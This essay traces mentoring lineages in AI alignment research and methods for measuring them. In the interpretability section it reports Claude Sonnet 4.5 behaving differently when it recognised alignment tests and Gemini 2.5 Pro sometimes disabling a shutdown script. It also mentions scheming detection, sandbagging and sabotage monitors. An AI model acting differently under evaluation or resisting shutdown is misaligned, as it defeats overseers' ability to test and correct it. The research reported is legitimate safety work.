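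In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) recounts how this group's ideas gave way to others. Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and then OpenAI, and now works on agent foundations himself. He recalls that in 2015 Nate Soares, a leading MIRI researcher, described MIRI's work as a search for what would remain unsolved even if the alignment challenge were far simpler. One such question is whether anyone could write down a safe goal for an AI if computing power were unlimited. In 2018, Yudkowsky warned readers not to look for direct links between this research and its eventual uses.

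The clearest mentoring link is from Soares to Thomas Larsen, the MATS fellow who later moved into policy and forecasting. Larsen kept his view of how serious the danger was, but he no longer works on understanding intelligence, so by Lakatos's standard he left the programme.

MIRI has since turned mainly to policy and public communication, and a few individuals carry on agent foundations research. Ngo thinks that three of them, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and the researcher known as davidad, are making very important progress. He also mentors several MATS fellows, but he has changed the research's central aim. As he understands it, MIRI wanted a theory of intelligence to build a safe AI from scratch, whereas he wants one that would help align the neural networks that companies are building anyway.

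A new employer may help the agenda survive. Resolution, a nonprofit set up in 2026, is pursuing theory as well as experiments because it doubts that the AI companies' experimental work will give enough confidence before someone trains a superintelligence. Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that Resolution offered him a post in agent foundations, then withdrew it for reasons unrelated to his research.

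### Paul Christiano and prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano began close to MIRI. From 2010 he was active on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky published much of his thinking, and he wrote several papers on agent foundations. He shared MIRI's fear that people could lose control of a powerful AI, but he came to reject its view of how such an AI would arise.

Christiano thought researchers might reach human-level AI by scaling up methods they already had, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AI. He also expected its abilities to grow gradually, where Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump. If Christiano was right, safety researchers could test their ideas on existing systems and improve them as the systems improved. Ngo, who is otherwise very critical of Christiano, thinks both predictions have proved correct.

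Christiano's programme allowed for different methods of supervision. His own proposal, iterated amplification, starts with a person who answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI assistant. Developers train a new assistant to imitate the whole team, give copies of it to the person, and repeat. Each assistant should be more capable than the last, and the team that trains it always includes a human. Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had similar aims. Irving proposed that AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and Leike proposed using AI helpers to evaluate other AIs' work.

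Christiano led OpenAI's language model alignment team before he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit. He later held senior technical posts at the US government's AI safety body and has returned to ARC as executive director. ARC is trying to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, in the hope of predicting when it will misbehave. This differs greatly from iterated amplification, but Christiano kept the core idea of working on ordinary networks that companies train with existing methods. He has also moved somewhat towards MIRI's position, and now thinks he underrated scientific understanding in 2016.

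The Alignment Research Center (ARC) trains people who carry on its work. One researcher who first came as an intern in 2022 was writing up ARC's progress three years later. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists Christiano as a mentor alongside Mike Winer, a statistical physicist who has co-written research with him. Christiano probably supervised Winer's work at ARC, and if so, Winer's fellows will be the second generation of researchers after Christiano. Some researchers leave ARC, including David Matolcsi, who has published a series of posts on its overall plan and the obstacles to it.

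The evaluation group METR also grew out of ARC, where Beth Barnes led it as a separate team. METR kept Christiano's assumption that researchers can learn about dangerous AI from today's models, but it tests what models can do instead of theorising about how they work. Barnes had worked on alignment at OpenAI and ran her own team at ARC, so Christiano may have been more of a colleague to her than a mentor, and it is doubtful that METR descends from him through mentoring.

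### Ngo's account of how the prosaic approach spread

The most widely used product of Christiano's programme is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Christiano, Irving and Leike treated RLHF as a first step towards supervising AIs more capable than people, but Ngo argues that the next step essentially never happened.

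In Ngo's history, RLHF became separated from its purpose at OpenAI. Researchers first used it to teach simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to language models. Dario Amodei, who led much of the company's safety work, pushed for larger models partly because he wanted to discuss human values with them. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this internally, but has found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from that period. Outsiders could therefore take Christiano's good judgement about alignment as support for the company's whole strategy.

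Irving then moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model in 2020 and later led work on a version trained with RLHF. Amodei left to co-found Anthropic, which set out in an early paper to create a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic's researchers were building a more capable product to have something to align, and they described this as alignment work.

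Very little of this spread involved mentoring. Irving, Leike and Amodei were established researchers who changed employers, and other people could learn the method from published papers. If Ngo's history is right, the alignment technique that has most affected the world reached all three companies mostly outside any research lineage. Mentors may still decide what a particular newcomer works on, but an agenda can become dominant without them.

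Ngo's more serious accusation is that many researchers were finding excuses for work that brought them money and prestige. His main example is the "overhang" argument, that it is safer to make progress now because if safety-minded researchers hold back, unused ideas and computing power will pile up and cause a sudden leap later. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whichever kind of progress they wanted to work on, and assumed that something else would slow AI down.

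In a reply to Ngo's post, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote that he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself. He argued that without trying RLHF first, nobody could tell whether debate worked because of the debating or merely because people were giving feedback. He also thought Ngo had ignored the benefits: today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Marks accepted that the overhang arguments look weak in hindsight.

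Another commenter defended a narrower version of them. Starting early brings dangerous AI sooner, but less hardware exists when the dangerous stage arrives. Progress through that stage should then be slower, leaving more time for safety research and for governments to respond. Ngo's observation that early progress speeds up later progress doesn't refute this, because the argument is about how long the dangerous stage lasts, not when it begins.

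Christiano's career also counts against the charge of ambition. He left OpenAI for a small theory group, as did Jacob Hilton, who had worked on a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ngo replied that people gain most of the prestige of working at a leading company within a few years. He was more impressed to learn that Yudkowsky had praised an early RLHF paper for measuring how far one could push the method before it broke down. This moved him a little towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet.

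Christiano and Ngo also disagree about how much RLHF mattered. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo pointed out that OpenAI's human raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times larger. But OpenAI had trained the small model to please those same raters, as Barnes noted, and Ngo later granted that correcting for this could greatly shrink the advantage.

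Ngo is convincing about how the method spread, because the same thing happened at three companies and left a public record. He is less convincing about motives, because he relies partly on remembered conversations and admits he can't show that an honest weighing of costs and benefits would have gone against RLHF. Marks's own job also shows that the original purpose has survived, at least in part of one company.

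A similar separation may be happening among newcomers to AI control. One commenter on Ngo's post thinks that many junior researchers copied the control experiments of Redwood Research, the nonprofit that developed the agenda, without understanding why Redwood had chosen them. The commenter blames training programmes that expect fellows to start building things within days, and suggests that fellows first spend six weeks reading Redwood's arguments. This is only one person's impression, but counting a mentor's descendants would miss the failure it describes. A fellow who learns the method without the reason for it can't tell when the work has stopped being useful, and will teach the next fellow the same way.

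### Chris Olah, Neel Nanda and Nanda's fellows

Olah's programme rests on a bolder assumption than Christiano's. Olah assumes that a trained neural network contains meaningful parts, and that a patient researcher can find them and work out how they fit together. A feature is something the network represents, such as a curved line in a picture, and a circuit is a group of connected features that computes something. A circuit might combine features for wheels, windows and car bodies to detect cars. Olah also expected different networks to develop similar features, so what researchers learned from one would help them understand others.

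Olah pursued this idea at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Ngo criticises Anthropic but exempts Olah's early work, and recalls how firmly most machine-learning researchers once believed that networks were black boxes. Neel Nanda worked on language models in Olah's team, according to Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda*, which summarises Nanda's own website. Nanda later moved to Google DeepMind, where he leads the interpretability team.

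Nanda made the programme much easier to join. He wrote TransformerLens, a software library for examining what happens inside a language model, and a good deal of teaching material. He has also mentored dozens of fellows at MATS. One of them, Joseph Bloom, was a fellow in winter 2023-24 and later maintained the library, according to MATS. Few mentoring relationships have left such clear evidence of what the mentee took from the mentor. Bloom now leads his own team, and Arthur Conmy, another former fellow, leads one at Google DeepMind, so the lineage from Olah now includes people who supervise others.

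Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast in 2025, said interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Mentoring must have contributed, but so did the free tools and tutorials, which anyone could use without meeting Nanda.

### Nanda's change of agenda

By the time of that interview, Nanda thought that the most ambitious form of interpretability was probably dead. His growing pessimism dates to mid-2024, according to *Neel Nanda* (MATS). In December 2025 his team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 2025) explained what the team would do instead.

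Much of their reasoning came from a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 improving these tools, and judged its progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what that meant for safety.

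The researchers learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few such features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. The features did help them discover unexpected things inside a model, including a goal other researchers had hidden there. When they already knew what they were looking for, simpler tools usually worked at least as well.

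Anthropic had just used one of those simpler tools to fix an important test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company was about to release, misbehaved in 0% of its existing alignment tests, apparently because it could tell that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had learned something that the model's developers needed to know, and they had done so without reverse-engineering the model.

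Nanda's team now starts from a safety goal, which it calls a North Star, and chooses a task on current models that would show progress towards it. If the goal is to detect an AI that is scheming, the task might be to find an objective that colleagues have trained into a model. The researchers try the easiest methods first. When they investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, they read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied.

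Although their lineage runs unbroken from Olah, Nanda and his colleagues gave up the aim that had united his programme, which Lakatos would call its hard core. They kept their skill with model internals and many of their tools, but they concede that the result isn't really mechanistic interpretability.

Ngo objected that this way of choosing projects discourages great discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could never have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept that he might be right and want some researchers to keep following their curiosity, though they disagree about how many. They argue that interpretability already has too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it. A long-standing critic of the field thought the change was overdue and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. That criticism is easier to make now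 than in 2021, but it is a fair warning about what can happen when a field has one admired founder and very productive teachers.

It is hard to tell whether Nanda's former fellows changed direction because he did. Two of them, Conmy and Josh Engels, helped write the announcement, but they were on his team, where continuing the old agenda would have been hard, and they may have helped change his mind. Bloom's work on models that deliberately underperform fits the new approach well, but the UK AI Security Institute would probably have wanted it whatever Nanda thought.

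Nobody has published a count for the other fellows. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, and it names several who were never Nanda's fellows. Many researchers outside his group reached similar conclusions before he did. If most of his alumni have become more pragmatic, they may have learned from the same failures that he did.

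A fair test of Nanda's continuing influence on his former fellows would use only those who finished before mid-2024 and now work elsewhere. It would compare their papers from before and after December 2025 with those of interpretability researchers who started at the same time under other mentors. If the former fellows changed direction more sharply, Nanda probably still had some influence on them. The test would exclude newer fellows because they learn the pragmatic approach from the start. MATS now tells applicants to his stream that their project could be as simple as reading and editing a model's written reasoning. Two people with the same mentor can therefore have learned opposite lessons about whether full reverse-engineering is worth attempting.

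### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Some of the pressure on Nanda to change came from outside Olah's lineage. Nanda and colleagues thank Rohin Shah, also at Google DeepMind, for having been right about many of their points well before they were. They also name Stephen Casper among those who made the case earlier. Shah and Casper both have ties to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. Shah did his doctorate there, and Casper did his at MIT under Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Russell's former students.

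Russell's core assumption is that people can't write down exactly what they want, so a machine that pursues a fixed objective will sooner or later do harm. He argues that a machine should instead be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues turned this into a mathematical model called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share the same goal but only the person knows what it is.

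The model gives a robot a reason to let people switch it off. Let U be the value, to the person, of something the robot is about to do. If the robot simply acts, it can expect the average value, E[U]. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it proposes the action and lets a person who knows U decide, it can expect

E[max(U, 0)],

which is never lower than either of the others. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, while deferring has one of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will stop the harmful action. The advantage disappears if the robot is already certain about U, and deferring can make things worse if the person often judges badly.

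A clear chain of doctoral supervision runs from Russell at CHAI to Hadfield-Menell to Casper, but the ideas have changed a lot from one to the next. Casper is better known for finding weaknesses in safety methods than for assistance games. Shah works at Google DeepMind on how to supervise advanced models. Adam Gleave, another of Russell's students, co-founded the research organisation FAR.AI and has studied how easily trained systems fail under attack. All three presumably still think that a stated objective will be partly wrong, but so does nearly everyone else in alignment, so this belief is weak evidence of descent from CHAI. CHAI's influence in 2026 seems to come more from where its former students work than from its original theory.

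### People with two mentors and founders with none

These are the main links, judged by the two conditions:

| Link | Relationship | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Soares to Larsen | MATS mentor | Yes, for the view of the danger |
| MIRI to Christiano | Shared research topic | No, collaboration only |
| Christiano to Irving | Colleagues at OpenAI | No, collaboration only |
| Christiano to Barnes | Her team began inside his organisation | Doubtful |
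| Olah to Nanda | Team leader at Anthropic | Yes |
| Nanda to Bloom and Conmy | MATS mentor | Yes |
| Shah to Nanda | Colleagues at Google DeepMind | No, collaboration only |
| Russell to Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral adviser | Yes |
| Hadfield-Menell to Casper | Doctoral adviser | Yes, though mainly for a general concern with safety |

Lists of authors would not show these differences. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has many authors, including Nanda, Conmy, Bloom, Casper and Jesse Hoogland. Nanda mentored Conmy and Bloom, but Hoogland came through Hubinger's stream and Casper through MIT.

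Hubinger is not in the table because he belongs to both Christiano's lineage and MIRI's. He interned under Christiano at OpenAI before becoming a researcher at MIRI, and his best-known idea combines MIRI's fear of an AI that has its own aims and hides them with Christiano's assumption that such an AI could emerge from ordinary training. Hubinger then mentored Hobbhahn, Hoogland and Johannes Treutlein, who therefore descend from both groups.

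A researcher's problem, methods and reason for doing the work can each come from a different source, so tracing them separately is more accurate than drawing a family tree that gives each researcher a single parent. However, someone has to judge where each part came from, and people who know the history well will sometimes disagree.

Mentoring can also come late. Ngo had worked at two AI companies before he turned to agent foundations, and he says he now receives a kind of mentorship he didn't get earlier. He thinks this is partly because some people in the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, were wary of him while he was seeking power. If so, they mentored him partly because he had already come to share their outlook.

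The founders had no mentor in the agendas they founded. Yudkowsky taught himself. Christiano took a doctorate in learning theory and Olah had senior colleagues at Google, but neither had a teacher who already worked on prosaic alignment or circuits. Mentoring can explain how these agendas lasted, but not how they started. Christiano's came partly from a public debate, an influence that a chart of mentoring links would not show. Before Christiano published his own view, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated whether AI would advance suddenly. Christiano built on Hanson's side but accepted more of Yudkowsky's view of what was at stake.

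## Tracing lineages with co-authorship and citation data

Biographies are enough to trace lineages among a few prominent researchers, but MATS alone has had 631 fellows, too many to research individually. Publication databases cover far more people, though they record papers rather than mentoring, so researchers who use them have to infer who mentored whom.

### What each kind of record shows

Take the engineer who tested whether a weak AI model could catch sabotage by a stronger one. Her paper lists her mentor, another fellow and a company researcher who lent her some code. It cites 40 earlier papers, thanks MATS and a second adviser, and uses several of her mentor's favourite terms. Each of these is a different kind of evidence:

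| Record | What it shows | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Who worked together | Mentors look the same as colleagues |
| Citation | Whose work she used | She may never have met them, or may think they are wrong |
| Acknowledgements and programme lists | Who mentored her | Many are incomplete, and some thanks are only polite |
| Text similarity | What she may have picked up from someone | People who study the same subject write alike anyway |

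Only the acknowledgements and the programme's own list identify her mentors directly. Citations are probably the weakest evidence of mentoring, because nearly everyone in a field cites its famous papers. *What holds AI safety together*, a co-authorship map by a group of social science PhD students, omits citations partly because it is hard to tell whether a citation is approving or critical.

### How separate safety and ethics researchers are

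Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often safety researchers work with researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, in a large co-authorship study titled *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Many of these were irrelevant, so a language model read the titles and abstracts and removed papers that weren't mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. On a sample of 120 papers, the model agreed with one human annotator on 109 and with the other on 113.

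Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the total number of keywords it matched. A score of 1 made it a safety paper, 0 an ethics paper, and anything in between a mixed paper. Authors got a score from all their papers in the same way. The rule is strict, since someone with nine safety papers and one ethics paper counts as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then removed everyone with only one paper, because the network was otherwise too sparse to analyse. That left 4,564 authors, of whom 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 mixed. The step is reasonable for comparing two fields, but it would undermine a study of mentoring because it discards 78% of the authors, including any fellow whose only paper at these conferences came from the fellowship.

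The main result is a homophily of 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller define this in words, as the share of links that join two authors of the same category, without explaining how they treat links to mixed authors. Their figures fit the formula

H = (S + E) / (S + E + X),

where S is the number of links between two safety authors, E the number between two ethics authors and X the number between a safety author and an ethics author. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links stay within safety, so S is about 2.77 times X. For ethics the figure is 68.2%, so E is about 2.14 times X. Putting these into the formula gives 4.91 / 5.91, or 83.1%.

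Links to mixed authors therefore seem to be missing from the calculation, although mixed authors make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller conclude that more than four in five collaborations stay inside one field, but this appears to hold only for collaborations among the other 49%. Within that group the separation is real, since random pairing would have put only about 51% of links within one field.

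Other results suggest a milder divide. Counting each co-authorship as one step, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, which is more than the 15.0% of pairs within ethics but less than the 23.6% of pairs within safety. Randomly relabelling the authors would put 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, so some separation remains.

A few well-connected people link safety and ethics research. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. This share is still 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from the two fields. Roytburg and Miller also call the connection extremely fragile, because the best-connected authors' share of these paths falls sharply as those authors are removed, but their own table doesn't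 show unusual fragility. Removing 200 authors cut the top 5%'s share from 88.1% to 50.8%, while in networks with randomly rewired links it fell much further, from 77.0% to 18.3%.

These results measure how separate two fields are, not who mentored whom. Two interpretability researchers from rival lineages both count as safety authors, and a link between a mentor and a fellow counts the same as one between two professors. However, Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data, so someone could apply the same measure to lineages by replacing the field labels with mentors' names.

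### A small example

In a hypothetical example, Ruth has mentored Ali, Ben and Cora, and Sam has mentored Dan, Eve and Finn. The eight have written five papers, each with a mentor as last author, as is common in experimental science. The table counts each pair of co-authors once, at their first joint paper.

| Authors | New links inside Ruth's lineage | New links inside Sam's lineage | New links between lineages |
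|---|---|---|---|
| Ali, Ben, Ruth | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cora, Ruth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan, Eve, Sam | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Eve, Finn, Sam | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben, Finn, Sam | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Nine of the 11 links (82%) are inside a lineage. The share is 4 / (4 + 2) = 67% for Ruth's lineage and 5 / (5 + 2) = 71% for Sam's. The overall share is higher than either because the two links between the lineages are included in both lineages' calculations but counted only once in the total. For the same reason, 83.1% is higher than both of the separate figures for safety and ethics.

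Eight people can form 28 pairs, 12 of them inside a lineage, so random pairing would put about 43% of co-author links inside a lineage. Ruth's and Sam's groups clearly write among themselves more than chance would predict. But we knew who belonged to which lineage before counting. If a researcher had sorted people into lineages by who wrote with whom, the sorting itself would have guaranteed a high share of links inside each lineage.

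Suppose that all eight join a company and put their names on one large paper. Every pair is then linked, and the share inside a lineage drops to 43%, as if the lineages didn't exist. *What holds AI safety together* limits this problem by giving each link on a paper with n authors a weight of 1/√(n − 1). With this weighting, and counting repeated collaborations, the one paper still lowers the share from 85% to 63%.

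Ruth might also generously leave her name off her fellows' papers. Only the link between Ali and Ben would remain inside her lineage, while two links would connect it to Sam's. Her share would fall from 67% to 33%, and Cora would have no links, even though Ruth's mentoring of all three had not changed.

### How genealogy studies infer advisers

Researchers who study other sciences often have to guess who advised whom. In *A Computational Model for Individual Scholars' Writing Style Dynamics*, Lazebnik and Rosenfeld (2025) found that public genealogy databases covered too few of the computer scientists in their data, so they treated each scientist's most frequent co-author during their first three years of publishing as their adviser. They considered it an advantage that this method could also identify unofficial advisers.

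In the example, the rule identifies the right mentor for Cora, Eve and Finn. It doesn't determine whether Ali's mentor is Ruth or Ben, or whether Dan's is Sam or Eve. Ben has written once each with Ali, Ruth, Finn and Sam, so he appears to have four mentors. Choosing the last author as the mentor would fix most of this, but Ben would still appear to have two, and some theoretical papers list their authors alphabetically, so the last author isn't necessarily the mentor.

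More elaborate methods use more clues. *Understanding the Advisor-advisee Relationship via Scholarly Data Analysis* (2020) trained a neural network on features such as how long each person had been publishing, how often two people had written together, and over how many years. The network identified 810,469 adviser–student pairs, with a precision of up to 94%. That precision is for ordinary academic careers, and a three-month fellowship leaves much less evidence. *Shifu2* (2020), which infers advisers across all fields, considers only people with at least ten papers and ten years of publishing, which would exclude almost all recent newcomers to alignment.

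Records of who advised whom avoid the need to guess mentorship from co-authorship, but they have gaps. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) matched about 14,000 adviser–student pairs from Academic Family Tree, a database that volunteers fill in, to their publications. Many records lacked the dates of supervision, so the study estimated them from the first joint paper, assuming a typical PhD length of four years. This method would be useless for MATS, where a fellow might have had a different mentor six months earlier.

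### Mentors' traces in writing style

The text of papers could reveal connections that author lists miss. *Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy* (Manzo, 2026) compared 2,501 pairs of advisers and students from the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a curated record of who supervised whom. It used only abstracts of solo-authored papers, so the student's text couldn't contain the adviser's sentences. A language model mapped each person's abstracts to a point, with people of similar styles close together.

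Advisers were 39.9% closer to their students than to a random author in the same field. The effect was smaller with two publicly available models, at 12.6% and 14.5%. Students of the same adviser also resembled each other. Even those who had studied at different universities were 30.4% closer than chance. People whose only link was a PhD from the same university were 3.2% closer.

Part of the similarity between advisers and students must have causes other than mentorship. Unrelated authors with the same surname were 18.1% closer than chance, presumably because many share a first language. Shared subject matter also contributes, since the effect fell from 43.2% to 26.7% when adviser and student worked in different fields.

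Manzo argues that advisers shape their students' style, because students' later papers are about 7% further from the adviser's than their early ones. He says this refutes the idea that students choose advisers who already write like them, but two people who were similar when they met could also drift apart as their interests change. Only writing from before the PhD could show whether the similarity was already there.

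Alignment researchers often post alone on forums, which gives this kind of study plenty of single-author text. But Manzo stopped at the end of 2023 because language models had begun to change how people write. Most MATS fellows arrived after that, so the style of their papers may owe more to an AI assistant than to a mentor. It would be safer to compare the problems they work on and the arguments they make, which also matter more to a lineage than style does.

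### Maps of alignment research

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is an early attempt to map the field from its texts. It covers 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish, and 707 arXiv preprints. The researchers used a language model to convert titles and abstracts into numbers, then used an algorithm to sort the results into five clusters, which they named agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

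The algorithm had no access to authors' names, yet different people dominated different clusters. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, for example, were among the most prolific authors in the alignment foundations cluster. Text alone can therefore identify communities that resemble the lineages, but it can't show who taught whom. The map is now mainly of historical interest because it predates most current work on control and model organisms.

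Newer maps are more detailed but don't trace mentoring either:

- *What holds AI safety together* covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors. Leading AI companies publish a lot but mostly with their own staff, and people who have worked at several institutions provide many of the connections.
- *A genealogy of AI safety* lists 323 events up to June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations. It follows research directions and institutions, so despite its title it contains no chains of mentors and mentees.
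- The 2025 *Shallow Review* sorts work into about 70 agendas. According to its *Methodology* page, the team asked an AI to rebuild the categories from the papers, but the results weren't very good, so people still drew the map by hand.

A commenter on *What holds AI safety together* thought 200 papers was far too few, since MATS alone had contributed to about 185. The commenter also suspected that fellowships were distorting the results. Fellowships draw their mentors from universities and companies, and a paper that came out of a fellowship may list only those institutions. The map's makers agreed that universities might look more central than they are, and promised to check.

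### Errors peculiar to alignment

Long author lists are the most visible problem. Kirchner and colleagues found papers with more than 60 authors. Each creates at least 1,830 co-author links, mostly between people who may hardly know each other. A lineage study could leave these papers out, but then it would miss newcomers whose only published work was at a large company.

Databases of academic papers also omit most forum posts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and acknowledges leaving out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The omission affects some lineages much more than others. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work as preprints, so a database of papers would make agent foundations look smaller and less connected than it is.

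Adding the forum's posts would bring in new errors. One of the most prolific writers on alignment foundations in the 2022 data used the pseudonym "Diffractor", and matching such names to papers takes inside knowledge. Most users couldn't list a co-author on a post until 2019, so early posts often don't show collaborations.

Unpublished company research hides lineages just as it hides persistence. Even the 2025 *Shallow Review* uses only public information and, by its own account, mostly captures work that someone could already write up as a paper.

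Finally, mentors differ in when they accept authorship. One may be listed on every paper from their stream after giving an hour of advice a week, while another may spend far longer on a project and ask only to be thanked in the acknowledgements. Co-authorship data would show a large lineage for the first mentor and none for the second.

These errors won't cancel out in a larger dataset, because nearly all of them favour mentors who do experiments, publish at conferences and co-author their fellows' papers. Counting descendants from author lists would therefore probably exaggerate the size of interpretability's lineages relative to those in theory or governance.

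### A dataset that would do the job

The simplest solution is to record mentoring directly. *Building the Brazilian Academic Genealogy Tree* (2017) shows that this can work for a whole country. It extracts adviser–student relationships from the CVs that Brazilian researchers keep on the Lattes Platform. Alignment programmes are even better placed to do this, because they already know which mentors and newcomers they matched.

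Each row of an alignment dataset would describe one mentoring relationship, and include:

- the mentor, any co-mentors, the fellow, the programme and the exact dates, including extensions;
- the project's problem, methods and threat model, and who chose them;
- roughly how many hours the mentor gave, and whether the mentor signed the paper;
- the fellow's earlier mentors, in this programme or elsewhere;
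- links to both people's papers and forum accounts, with their consent;
- the fellow's later work, including a broad label for research that an employer keeps private.

Several programmes already keep lists of the papers they have contributed to. The commenter who criticised the 200-paper map guessed that these lists would total 400 or 500 papers, which would be a good start. Researchers could also use the recorded pairs to test the guessing rules and find out how often the most frequent early co-author was the mentor.

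To help separate influence from selection, the dataset should also include something each fellow wrote before the programme. A fair test would compare the fellow's own mentor with another mentor on the same agenda whom the fellow had also ranked highly:

extra convergence = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀),

where A is the similarity between the fellow's writing and the actual mentor's, B is the similarity with the other mentor's, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the programme. Suppose A rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and B from 0.38 to 0.48. The fellow has moved 0.15 towards the actual mentor but also 0.10 towards someone who never taught them, which leaves 0.05 that the mentor might explain. Both mentors' texts should date from before the programme, because mentors can pick up ideas from their fellows too.

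## Lab mentors, hiring and the pull toward work that labs recognise

A mentor who works at an AI company can help a fellow get a job, which a list of co-authors doesn't show. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build some of the most capable AI systems and employ many of the people who try to make those systems safe. Newcomers know this, and some may pick a topic with a company job in mind before they meet a mentor.

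Work is lab-legible if a hiring team at one of these companies can easily recognise its value. The engineer's tests of whether a weak model can spot sabotage by a stronger one are a good example, since a company could soon use such a monitor. A theorem about how an ideal agent would reason usually isn't lab-legible, even if it later turns out to be more important.

### How a project can lead to a job

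Suppose the engineer's mentor works at one of these companies. For twelve weeks he reads her code and sees how she responds when an experiment fails and whether she catches her own mistakes. With an extension, he may see more than a year of her work. When his team has a vacancy, he can recommend her, or hire her himself if he leads the team. The same team would judge an outside applicant on a CV, a coding test and a few hours of interviews.

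Several of the careers described in MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* fit this pattern. Nina Panickssery worked under Evan Hubinger in summer 2023 on steering a language model by adjusting its internal activity, then joined Anthropic, where Hubinger also works. Dan Valentine now works at Anthropic too, as does his former mentor, Ethan Perez. Valentine credits Perez with introducing him to future collaborators and getting him access to more models and computing power.

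Some former fellows now mentor others. Panickssery has supervised several cohorts at MATS and SPAR. Sara Price attended MATS in 2024, according to MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*. She now leads alignment training at Anthropic and mentored MATS fellows in summer 2026.

Johannes Treutlein's case is less clear, because Hubinger mentored him while still at MIRI, and Treutlein started a PhD before joining Anthropic. Non-profits hire this way too. Cody Rushing worked on AI control with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and MATS now lists Rushing as working at Redwood. MATS chose all of these former fellows except Price for its home page, so their careers show that the route exists but not how many fellows take it.

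### Information, access and choice of topic

A mentor who has watched a fellow work for months can tell a company how good the fellow is. Suppose 100 fellows look equally promising on paper, but only 30 would do well at the company. Their mentors endorse 80% of those 30, which is 24 people, and mistakenly endorse 20% of the other 70, which is 14. Of the 38 endorsed fellows, 63% would do well, compared with 30% of the original group. The 62 fellows without an endorsement are worse off than before, because only six of them would do well and the company can infer that their chances are lower.

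A mentor's recommendation can also get someone's application read when it would otherwise sit among thousands, even if the mentor tells the team nothing new about her ability. If two engineers are equally good, the one with a mentor at the company has a better chance of an interview.

Newcomers may also choose topics because companies hire for them. A mathematician who prefers theory might hear that companies want people who can run experiments, and apply to a control stream instead. He already seems keen on control when he meets his mentor, and after a few months his interest may be real.

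Of these effects, better information would mostly change which people get jobs, while access would favour whichever agendas the company mentors teach. Newcomers' choice of topic could matter more than either, because it also affects the work of people no company ever hires.

Better information can still favour some agendas over others, because a few months of work mostly show how well someone executes. In the listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts of its own fellowship, Anthropic asks for people who can implement ideas quickly and communicate clearly. MATS's *Anthropic* describes a stream for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". Anthropic cares much more about execution than about credentials, which helps talented people without the usual CV. But someone whose best idea needs two years of thought would have little to show her mentor by the end of a fellowship.

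### What alumni say helped them

The most direct evidence on references comes from MATS's 2025 alumni survey, which also asked how the programme had helped people:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
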